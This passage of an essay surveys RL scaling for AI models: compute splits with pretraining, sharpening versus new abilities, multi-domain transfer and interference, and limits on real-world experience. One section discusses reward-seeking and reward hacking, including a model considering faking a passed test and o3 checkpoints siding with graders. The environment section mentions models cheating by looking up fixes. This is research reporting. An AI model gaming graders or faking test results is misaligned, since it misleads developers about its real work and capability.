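Another coding company, Cognition, took the same route. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (2026), Baronio, Pan and colleagues describe expanding their RL infrastructure to handle 100 times more compute while keeping the previous version's pretrained model. An early checkpoint scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. They had also changed the training recipe, and the run was not finished, so this result doesn't show how much 100 times more compute would raise the score.

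Cursor next improved the pretrained model. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and gave it more pretraining on code before RL. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the new model scored 37% higher than Composer 1.5 on Cursor's own coding benchmark. This gain combines the effects of the new starting model, the extra pretraining and the RL, which the report doesn't separate.

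For Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same starting model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had learned through RL to solve most of its training problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* also announced a much larger model, which Cursor was training from scratch with ten times the total compute. So Cursor has alternated between pretraining and RL, much as a developer with a growing budget should, judging by the chess results.

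These shares also depend on who pays for pretraining. Cursor didn't have to pay for the original pretraining of Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot, which developed the model, had already released it. Spending heavily on RL can be the best use of money for a company in that position, even if the same split would be wasteful for a company paying for both stages.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

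How much RL's share of training compute should grow depends partly on whether RL can give a pretrained model new abilities or only make its existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing ones more reliable, developers who want new abilities should put more compute into pretraining.

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL models did better than the original models with one attempt but worse with many. The original models could also already produce the reasoning in the RL models' answers. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model more likely to use good reasoning it could already produce, an effect often called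 sharpening. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new kinds of reasoning.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the ranking can reverse when models get more attempts. Before RL, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model averages 96% and the RL model 50%.

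Real changes are usually smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points after RL, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do, but one run and a drop of 3.4 points are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Length limits can also confuse the comparison. If the original model runs out of tokens before it answers, RL may only have taught it to finish in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a solution as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. By this test, RL rarely extended what the models could solve. The test can overcount new knowledge, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so the scarcity of new solutions is more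 convincing.

Several other results suggest that RL can discover new abilities, though most of them have another possible explanation. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained with three rounds of RL did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16. The researchers took this as evidence of new abilities. But the result would be nearly the same if the agent could only solve the same problems in an eighth as many attempts. Yue and colleagues' objection also concerns much larger numbers of attempts than 16.

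*Ring-Zero* (2026) tested large numbers of attempts per problem on a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early in RL and then levelled off, while the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* attributes this to RL first bringing out abilities that pretraining had left dormant and then making them reliable. When Cursor trained Composer 2, the model's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose throughout.

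Differences in training before RL may explain some of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. They suspect that sharpening appears when a model has already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, so RL can do little more than refine them.

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. Pure sharpening would raise each probability to some power α and rescale the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order never changes, so a correct move in third place stays there and becomes less likely.

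Shen and colleagues found that this rule described the average effect of RL but fitted individual positions poorly. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These mixed effects help explain why RL raised pass@1 throughout while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than using the same compute for RL.

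However, the model has a 93% chance of playing a move with a 4% probability at least once in 64 tries, so Yue and colleagues could still call an increase in that probability sharpening. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the strictest definition of a new ability, which requires a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so by that definition even the random chess model can already solve every puzzle, given about 8×10^22 attempts.

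The compute RL needs depends less on whether an ability is new than on how rare it was before RL. With modest compute, RL can build on a solution that appears once in 100 attempts. If the solution appears once in a billion attempts, RL needs a billion attempts, a reward for partial progress, or easier tasks that lead up to it. Pretraining reduces the compute RL needs when it makes such solutions more common.

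### The bet on experience alone

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks human data will eventually limit AI. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argued for agents that go beyond imitating people by learning from interacting with the world. According to Fortune (2026), Silver had long argued that only RL could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge.

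Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. The company plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic movement. Huang and Lin of Sequoia, one of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the method has no pretraining and "no human data to shortcut the system".

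Go provides the best evidence for this approach. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. Huang and Lin put the gain at about 1,300 Elo points, from 3,700 to more than 5,000. AlphaGo Zero also had a redesigned network, so discarding the human games can't account for the whole gain. But the result shows that an agent can reach superhuman strength without human games.

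The research on sharpening gives Silver another argument. If RL mostly selects from reasoning that a pretrained model already has, a model that starts from human text may be hard to train beyond human ideas. Starting from a random network avoids that problem but provides no useful knowledge. In Go, exact rules and self-play made up for this, but Ineffable also hopes to rediscover language, science and mathematics, where an agent won't always have both.

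The company expects to need a lot of hardware. Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable would run one of its largest clusters of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and said that learning from experience requires "enormous computational scale". The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), offers the companies it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. None of these announcements includes a FLOP figure. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $12 billion a year. At that rate, the full $1.1 billion would pay for about a month of that capacity.

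Ineffable is relying on more than hardware, though. In the Google Cloud announcement, Silver said that training frontier models "requires more than just raw compute". NVIDIA, which is designing training systems with the company, wrote that learning from such experience "may require novel model architectures and training algorithms". Junhyuk Oh, one of Ineffable's senior recruits, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, according to Kahn. The superlearner is still a plan, as the company had no product in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

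Sutton is also committed to learning from experience but has a very different goal for compute. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their target as a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. A single modern AI chip uses dozens of times that much power, so a larger data centre would not bring Oak Lab closer to its target.

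## Is one agent for many domains cheaper to train than many specialists?

A developer who wants AI for a thousand fields could train a thousand specialists and send each task to the right one. Training one general agent would be cheaper only if practice in some fields reduced the practice needed in others, which researchers call transfer. Experiments have shown transfer between similar tasks, such as picking up different kitchen tools. They have also shown that training on some tasks together can worsen the results, and in those cases changing the method has often helped more than extra training.

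Training one network on many domains does not save compute by itself. Training a network on a million tokens of chess and a million tokens of chemistry takes as much compute as training two networks of the same size on a million tokens of one subject each. The single network saves compute only if it needs fewer tokens in total. When training on one task lowers performance on another, which is called negative transfer or interference, the developer has to add training or enlarge the network to compensate.

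Suppose that training for n domains takes n^k times the compute of training for one. Separate specialists give k = 1, so a thousand domains take a thousand times the compute of one. Nobody knows the value of k for a general agent. If transfer lowered it to 0.7, a thousand domains would take 126 times the compute of one, and if interference raised it to 1.3, about 7,900 times. The earlier budget of 8×10^25 FLOP for a thousand domains would then range from a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute to about 1.25 times that amount.

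### Gato and XLand

DeepMind's Gato (2022) handled 604 tasks with one network of about 1.2 billion parameters. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. But Gato learned by imitation, not by RL. Many of the recordings it copied came from specialist agents that researchers had already trained by RL, so training Gato took compute on top of what those specialists had used.

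A year earlier, DeepMind had used RL to train agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world with automatically generated games. An agent might have to put a purple cube next to a yellow sphere in one game and hide from an opponent in another. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, about one and a half times as many as the record Craftax run, on 3.4 million tasks in some 700,000 games. These agents could make progress in almost every new game the generator produced and play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never practised.

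All XLand games used the same physics and gave agents the same body and first-person view, and their goals were combinations of simple relations between objects and players. XLand was therefore one very large domain. Its agents could not read a web page, write a program or play an Atari game.

DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) plays many commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. It is built on Gemini, Google's language model, and learned from recordings of people playing before it practised by itself. Its breadth is therefore weak evidence of how well RL alone transfers between games.

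### How one task damages another

Interference happens because tasks share parameters. Each task has its own gradient, and the usual method adds the gradients together.

In a network with only two parameters, the gradient might be (4, 1) from mathematics problems and (−1, 1) from conversations. Adding them gives the update, (3, 2). For a small step, the improvement on a task is the sum of each number in its gradient times the matching number in the update. Mathematics improves by 4×3 + 1×2 = 14, but conversation changes by −1×3 + 1×2 = −1, so the agent gets worse at conversation even though it has just practised it.

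Two gradients conflict when the same calculation, applied to the pair, gives a negative number, as it does here (−3). An existing remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

The method adjusts the second gradient in the same way. In the example, the two gradients become (2.5, 2.5) and about (−0.29, 1.18), which sum to (2.21, 3.68). Mathematics improves by 12.5 instead of 14, and conversation improves by 1.5 instead of getting worse.

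More chips would not remove this kind of conflict. They would let the developer use more examples per update, which measures each gradient more precisely, but the sum of two precise gradients can still harm one of the tasks. A larger network may help by giving each task more parameters that the other doesn't need. Gradient surgery doesn't help when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because it cancels both and the agent learns nothing from that step.

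### Twenty-six Atari games in one network

*One Model for All Tasks* first trained an existing agent, UniZero, on eight Atari games at once. The agent learned Pong and kept the skill. In Seaquest and Chopper Command, which are harder, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed as training continued. At about the same time, many of the network's neurons became inactive and its internal signals grew uncontrollably large. The researchers think the gradients from the easy games overwhelmed those from the hard ones, a process that resembles the interference between skills within a single game.

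They tried several fixes. Labelling each game for the network sped up early learning but did not prevent the collapse. Adjusting the gradients of the different games made each training step about 40% slower and helped only in some games. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks. Two games that use different experts no longer overwrite each other's parameters. Once the router has settled, the conflict between two tasks in such a layer is at most roughly

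G · U/(ab)

where a and b are the numbers of experts that the two tasks use, U is the number they share, and G is the largest conflict within any one expert. If each game uses two experts and they share one, the limit is a quarter of G. If they share none, the experts have no conflict, but they can't pass anything useful from one game to the other either.

The resulting agent, ScaleZero, learned all 26 games of the Atari 100K benchmark. The researchers compared it with 26 separate UniZero agents and with one UniZero agent trained on every game:

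| Agent | Networks | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one game each | 26 | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero, all games | 1 | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero, all games | 1 | 39% | 16% |

A score of 100% is average human performance. ScaleZero matched the specialists' mean, but its median was about a quarter lower. The new design raised the shared network's mean by eight points but did not change its median, so large gains in a few games, such as Seaquest, probably account for most of the improvement. The specialists were also a weak baseline, since EfficientZero's separate networks had scored about five times as high in 2021 with the same amount of play.

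ScaleZero also came close to the specialists on other kinds of task. On 18 simulated robot tasks, its mean score was 2% lower and its median 1% higher. It tied with them on three of four text adventures and scored slightly lower on the fourth. In another version, the agent stopped practising each robot task once it had solved it, and the researchers added small sets of new parameters for the remaining tasks. This version matched the specialists with 28.5% fewer steps of experience than ordinary ScaleZero. Part of that saving came from not practising solved tasks, which a developer can also do when training specialists.

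### Larger networks and more varied data

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models of different sizes on the same 26 games. A world model is a network that learns to predict what a game will do next, so that an agent can practise on the predictions instead of in the game. Kim trained the models on recordings of 100,000 moves from each game, played by trained agents with some random moves mixed in.

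When each game had its own model, larger models did better in 12 games and about the same in 6. In another 6, they did worse on play they had not seen because they had overfitted the small set of recordings for that game. In the last two, performance got worse and then better as the models grew. By contrast, once a single model trained on all 26 games was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, never hurt its predictions in any game. Kim attributes this to the variety of the data, which made it harder to overfit any one game.

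So a developer who trains on many games can add parameters without first checking whether each game benefits. But specialists of the same size as the shared model still predicted their own games better. Training all 26 specialists takes about as much compute as training the shared model, if both kinds of model see every recording equally often. The specialists therefore gave better predictions for the same training compute, although the developer has to store 26 networks.

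Kim trained game-playing agents only inside the single-game models, and these agents typically recovered about 77% of the original players' performance. No one has yet tested whether the steadier shared model would also produce better players.

### One robot run instead of sixteen

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) measured how much training was needed more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They used RL to further train π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. All the tasks involved picking up objects such as boxes, ladles and forks in simulated homes. Before RL, the robot succeeded about 30% of the time.

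In one method, the robot's own network stayed fixed while a critic scored 32 candidate movements at a time, and the robot chose the highest-scoring one. Training 16 separate critics took 2.9 times as many updates as training one critic on all 16 tasks to a similar average improvement.

However, both approaches used 3,200 episodes, with 20 per task in each of ten rounds. If updates made up half the cost of training, cutting them by a factor of 2.9 would lower the total by about a third. The saving would be smaller on physical robots, where collecting episodes takes most of the time and money. The specialists also remained slightly better on average at the tasks they had practised.

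The larger potential saving is on tasks that the robot never practises. After training on a single task, it often became worse at picking up other objects. As Korniak and colleagues raised the number of training tasks to 144, training began to improve the robot's performance on unpractised tasks instead of harming it. With the best method, which uses the critic to retrain the robot's own network, success rose by as much as 58 percentage points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 points on unfamiliar objects. A developer could get such gains on a new object without extra practice.

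Transfer depended on how similar the objects were. Practice with spatulas seems to have helped with forks and knives, which need a similar grip. Variety among objects mattered more than variety among rooms. Training on one object in 16 rooms barely helped with new objects, whereas training on more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms.

The learning method also made a large difference. Imitating the robot's own successful attempts produced much less transfer than using a critic, even with the most varied training. Retraining the whole network was not always best. It made the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles, while the method that left the network fixed eventually made it better.

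When Korniak and colleagues moved to LIBERO, a benchmark with more varied tasks, they found forgetting on new tasks but no comparable transfer. The favourable results therefore cover only one robot model picking up objects in simulation. That is closer to training within one large domain, as in XLand, than to training an agent that also does chemistry.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

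Language models can practise subjects that look much less alike. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one subject, then tested them on all four. The table gives the gain from training in percentage points:

| Practised | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
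| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The logic problems were all puzzles about working out who is lying and who is telling the truth, so they are unlikely to have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that any of the four kinds of training helped it use what it knew. They think pretraining had included much less logic and puzzle material, so the model had to learn those subjects by training on them directly.

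If that explanation is right, transfer will save the least compute in fields that human text covers poorly, which is where a general agent most needs RL. An agent may get better at a well-covered field after practicing almost any task, but it needs separate tasks and compute to learn an unfamiliar one. The experiment used one small model, and larger models may have more latent ability for RL to bring out.

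Yang and colleagues also trained models on several subjects in sequence. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0% across the three subjects, while training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 56.3%. Both sequences used the same problems, so changing only the order made a difference of nearly 14 points. Much of that difference came from training on mathematics after science, which lowered the science score from 38% to 25%.

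A model trained on all three subjects mixed throughout scored 71.9%, compared with 69.7% for three specialists tested on their own subjects. The mixed model had the same 5,000 problems per subject as the specialists, so it was slightly better but needed about as much practice as all three combined. Its advantage is uncertain. Nearly all of it came from logic, where the mixed model scored 95% and the specialist 88%, but the logic specialist had scored 98% in tests during its own training.

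### When the subjects need different habits

In mathematics, science and logic, training rewards a correct answer at the end of a chain of reasoning. Conversation has no single correct answer, and it proved harder to combine with mathematics. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on both mathematics and conversation. An automatic check graded the mathematics, and another neural network scored the conversations.

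Training on one subject after the other caused forgetting: a model trained on conversation and then on mathematics became much worse at conversation. Earlier training also limited later learning, which Cai and colleagues call rigidity. A model trained on mathematics first ended up 9.6 points worse at conversation than one trained only on conversation. In the reverse order, the model ended up only 1.3 points worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics.

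Cai and colleagues trace the difference to how varied the model's choices are. Training on mathematics made its next words more predictable, while training on conversation made them less predictable. A model trained on mathematics first explores fewer kinds of reply when it moves to conversation, so it has less to learn from. They therefore recommend starting with the subject that keeps the model's choices varied.

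Mixing the subjects did not solve the problem either, because their gradients often conflicted. Even a model whose training was 90% mathematics did worse at mathematics than a specialist.

Cai and colleagues then applied gradient surgery separately to each part of the network, since two subjects may conflict in some parts and agree in others. Compared with ordinary mixing, the average score across mathematics, conversation, instruction following and general knowledge and reasoning rose from 25.9 to 30.2 for a Llama model and from 40.4 to 44.9 for a Qwen model. Applying surgery to the whole network's gradient at once had already raised the scores to 30.1 and 44.2, so working part by part added little. With three training subjects, the part-by-part version had a clear advantage on Llama, at 32.6 against 30.3. Most of the improvement was in conversation, and Llama's mathematics score fell slightly.

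The surgery added almost no compute to training, so the gain came from the algorithm. Cai and colleagues also doubled the number of training steps, which comes close to testing the effect of more compute with the algorithm held fixed. With the extra steps, the model trained on conversation and then mathematics got worse at both, while the model trained with surgery continued to improve.

### The damage from narrow practice

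Agents that act over many steps can lose skills in the same way. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, household chores and a simulated science laboratory.

In the main comparison of all four environments, training an agent in one environment lowered its scores in the other three. Training on household chores raised success at chores by 61 points but lowered success in the laboratory from 18% to 10%, even though both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. Training on Sokoban did less damage, although a grid puzzle looks much less like laboratory work. Realism and surface similarity therefore predicted transfer poorly.

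The less harmful environments tended to have longer descriptions and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall in a household, to the descriptions in about half of the episodes. This raised success in the other environments by a relative 33% for the shopping agent and 6% for the Sokoban agent. Most of those scores were still lower than before RL.

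Showing the model examples from an environment before RL also protected its skill in that environment. Without examples, training on Sokoban reduced the model's success in the online shop by 56%. With examples from the shop, the drop was 11%. But the examples did not include Sokoban, and the model's skill at it became more fragile. After training in the shop, success at Sokoban fell by 36% in the model that had seen the examples, but rose by 2% in the model that had not.

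These results suggest that a general agent trained on one field after another needs continued exposure to every earlier field whose skills it has to keep. That exposure may take much less compute than the original training, since examples alone prevented most of the loss in the shop, but the amount needed grows with the number of fields.

Variety helped with visual tasks too. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments in ten categories, from geometry problems to arcade games. Training on categories that involved many different skills improved performance widely, while narrow training could make a model worse at other categories. Both effects were stronger in tasks with many turns. None of the three RL algorithms they compared was consistently best. Giving the model a caption of the image and the rules of the game mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Without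 the rules, the model sometimes learned nothing, so the limit in those cases was information that a person could supply in a few sentences.

### The strategies that varied training favours

Varied training can also spread strategies that developers don't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, with compute fixed, more varied training gives an advantage to strategies that work across many environments.

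Training on more environments favors strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one can be reinforced by at most 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, the maximum is 10. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases. Such strategies include careful planning, which a developer would want, and reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

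Reward-hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that a model can do this without reward-seeking, or seek reward without hacking. For example, a reward-seeking model might consider faking a passed test, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that the grader would notice. It then behaves as the developer wanted, but does so because of the grader.

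Reward-seeking complicates any measurement of transfer. If a model becomes better at guessing what graders want, its scores could rise in a hundred environments at once, as though it had learned a general skill, but the gain might disappear in work that nobody grades. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it is very unlikely at the start.

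The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of RL and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, because the models differ in size and in how much RL they received. Testing the prediction would require varying the number of environments while holding compute fixed, which neither study did.

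## Can more hardware supply the experience that science and long tasks require?

More chips give an agent more practice only where a computer can provide it. A data centre can run thousands of copies of a program, but it can't make cells grow faster or repeat an election. Developers can turn compute into experience almost directly in mathematics and much of programming. For laboratory science and long projects that depend on other people, they also need real experiments, accurate simulators or skills that carry over from other domains.

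### What an environment must provide

Methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same problem, so each attempt has to start from the same state. This is easy in programming because the developer can pack the code and its supporting software into a container, a package that runs the same way every time, and open a fresh copy for each attempt. It is much harder in sales, where each attempt involves a different customer. Suppose 16 copies of an agent each write to a different customer and 4 of them make a sale. Those four may have written better emails or just had keener customers, but training reinforces their emails either way.

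The copies also have to run side by side. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the infrastructure behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once. Each copy has to be fast as well. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* point out that resetting the environment and computing the reward often limit training speed. If a model takes one minute to write a program and the tests take nine, a chip that writes twice as fast only shortens the episode from 10 minutes to 9.5.

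Finally, the agent must not be able to earn the reward by cheating. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in 2026, repeatedly heard that this mattered most. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the same code. If a model solves a problem honestly in 2% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 10%, five out of six rewards go to cheating, so extra compute mostly trains the model to cheat.

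Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one. A developer who buys more chips gets through the useful tasks sooner and needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Checkable but hard to repeat

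In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who writes with Kourabi) pointed out that AI was improving much more slowly at computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and programs through a screen, than at coding or mathematics. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, which helps with RL, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he blamed the slow progress partly on a lack of what he calls grindability. A domain is grindable if many copies of an agent can attempt the same task in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would soon block them if they all tried the same checkout. Dwarkesh Patel thinks grindability matters as much as verifiability.

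Slow progress in computer use is not strong evidence for this by itself. He also mentions that pretraining includes much less good visual data than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of a model's context.

Developers can work around the problem by building clones of Gmail, Slack and other software, and Dwarkesh Patel expected fast progress once AI could write accurate clones itself. AI has become better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. These results don't show how much clones contributed to the improvement.

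His harder cases are winning lawsuits, building a business and getting a candidate elected. One attempt can take months or years, and nobody can replay it a thousand times with small changes to find out which action determined the outcome. With so little experience, an agent would need high sample efficiency, which more chips don't directly provide.

Developers hope to get around this by training models on millions of checkable tasks, which would produce a general problem-solver that can learn politics or business on the job. Dwarkesh Patel calls whether this will work an open empirical question. He sees a hint that it may not in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones, but Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

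He also suggests two ways to learn more from scarce experience. In one, a model works on a real project for a long session, and the developer then trains the original model to make the predictions it would make if it could see the whole session. This needs no automatic check and gives a training signal for every token. The other, which he calls dreaming, uses far more compute. The model would build a simulation of the work it has seen and practise there, much as EfficientZero did with Atari games. He considers this much more speculative, because an office is harder to simulate than a game.

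### From ten seconds to a month

The table compares how many results 100 copies of an environment could produce in a year. The times are illustrative and exclude the time the model takes to write its answer.

| Source of feedback | Time per attempt | Results per year | What adds more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 10 seconds | 315 million | Processors |
| Physics simulator | 1 minute | 53 million | Processors |
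| Software test suite | 5 minutes | 10.5 million | Processors |
| Wet laboratory | 1 week | 5,200 | Rigs, staff and materials |
| Project with other people | 1 month | 1,200 | More projects and people |

The laboratory figure assumes 100 rigs that each run one experiment a week, or 5,200 experiments a year. Under the earlier budget's starting assumptions (10^11 active parameters and 100,000 tokens per attempt), a model would need about 4×10^20 FLOP to plan all of them and learn from the results. That is a ten-millionth of the compute the Abilene data centre could supply for one training run. Building ten times as many rigs would raise the total to 52,000 results a year, whereas adding chips would not increase it.

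With current methods, 5,200 results are very few. If each is a pass or a fail, they carry at most 5,200 bits. Khatri and colleagues used 768 answers for each update, so a year of this laboratory's results would be enough for fewer than seven updates. If each experiment in a line of research depends on the last, that research could advance at most 52 steps a year, however many rigs the laboratory had.

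Long projects vary more than the table suggests. If a job takes a person a month because there is a lot of code to write, an agent may finish it in hours, and the whole project can run in a container. But if most of the month is spent waiting for customers or regulators, faster chips save very little time.

### The price of a task

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. The environment is a separate cost. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000, but one such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

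At those prices, the 10 million tasks in the earlier budget would cost $2 billion to $20 billion. Generating all the attempts would cost about $1 billion by Nesov's figures, so writing the tasks could cost more than running them. But practice on each task may use more compute than that budget assumed. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute per task, which would come to $24 billion for 10 million tasks.

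Automation can make some tasks much cheaper to create. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A change had to meet several conditions, including that at least one test failed before it and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 proposed changes. Another method uses a language model to add bugs to working code. Developers can therefore use compute to create new environments as well as to run them, at least in a field where people have already written millions of tests. Elsewhere the results can be poor. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that developers of website clones often "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful".

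Environments still take a small share of spending. Anthropic had discussed paying more than $1 billion for them over a year, while forecasts put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $19 billion in 2026. The larger spending on compute doesn't make it the limit, though. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while producing more tasks was the "number one bottleneck". Another said this problem held back the company's revenue, which suggests that customers wanted more good tasks than they could buy. But both founders sell environments, so they have an interest in saying that good tasks are scarce.

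### Reinforcement learning in the laboratory

Several organisations are trying to use laboratories as environments. Periodic Labs, a start-up, wants to train an AI scientist. Kourabi and Patel describe its plan, in which models test an idea in increasingly accurate simulators before a physical experiment supplies the reward. Medra, another start-up, is building a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and intends to supply data to model developers. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to simple robots so that the model could propose a change to a laboratory procedure, receive the result and try again without human help. A loop like that can improve the procedure without changing the model's parameters, so it isn't necessarily RL.

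Cost is a serious obstacle. Kourabi and Patel write that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. A million experiments at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion. If each rig ran one experiment a week, finishing them in a year would take about 19,000 rigs.

When experiments are this expensive, it makes sense to spend a lot of compute on choosing them. At $10 per million tokens, a model could write 10 million tokens of reasoning before each $1,000 experiment and raise the cost by only 10%. If this increased the share of experiments that succeeded from 1% to 5%, the 100 rigs would produce 260 successes a year instead of 52. Compute can replace some experience in this way, but only as far as the model can predict results from what people already know.

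Published results are an imperfect substitute for new experiments, because even basic measurements often differ between papers. A model can do a lot with good data where it exists. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 known examples, without RL, but the 100 rigs would need 33 years to produce that many results. Kourabi and Patel conclude that RL on physical experiments needs more efficient algorithms, which contradicts the hardware argument.

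### Simulation for robots

The best argument that more compute can supply experience is that a good simulator removes the wait for real-world results. Robots are the main test case, since real practice is slow and breaks things. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argued in November 2026 that robots will develop as language models did, first by imitating people on a large scale and then by improving through RL in simulation. Robotics has no equivalent of the web to pretrain on, and Vedder thinks people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. He expects the winning method to copy real situations into a conventional simulator, train there and then return to the real robot.

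Companies are already building parts of this. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many reusable simulated versions. According to Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), NVIDIA and its partners are moving from simulated walking to finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. AI can also help build the simulators. O'Shei's *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (2026) discusses experiments in which coding agents set up the simulation and wrote the reward rules without any human demonstrations. An agent could vary the shape of a disposal box until a robot arm reliably dropped a syringe into it.

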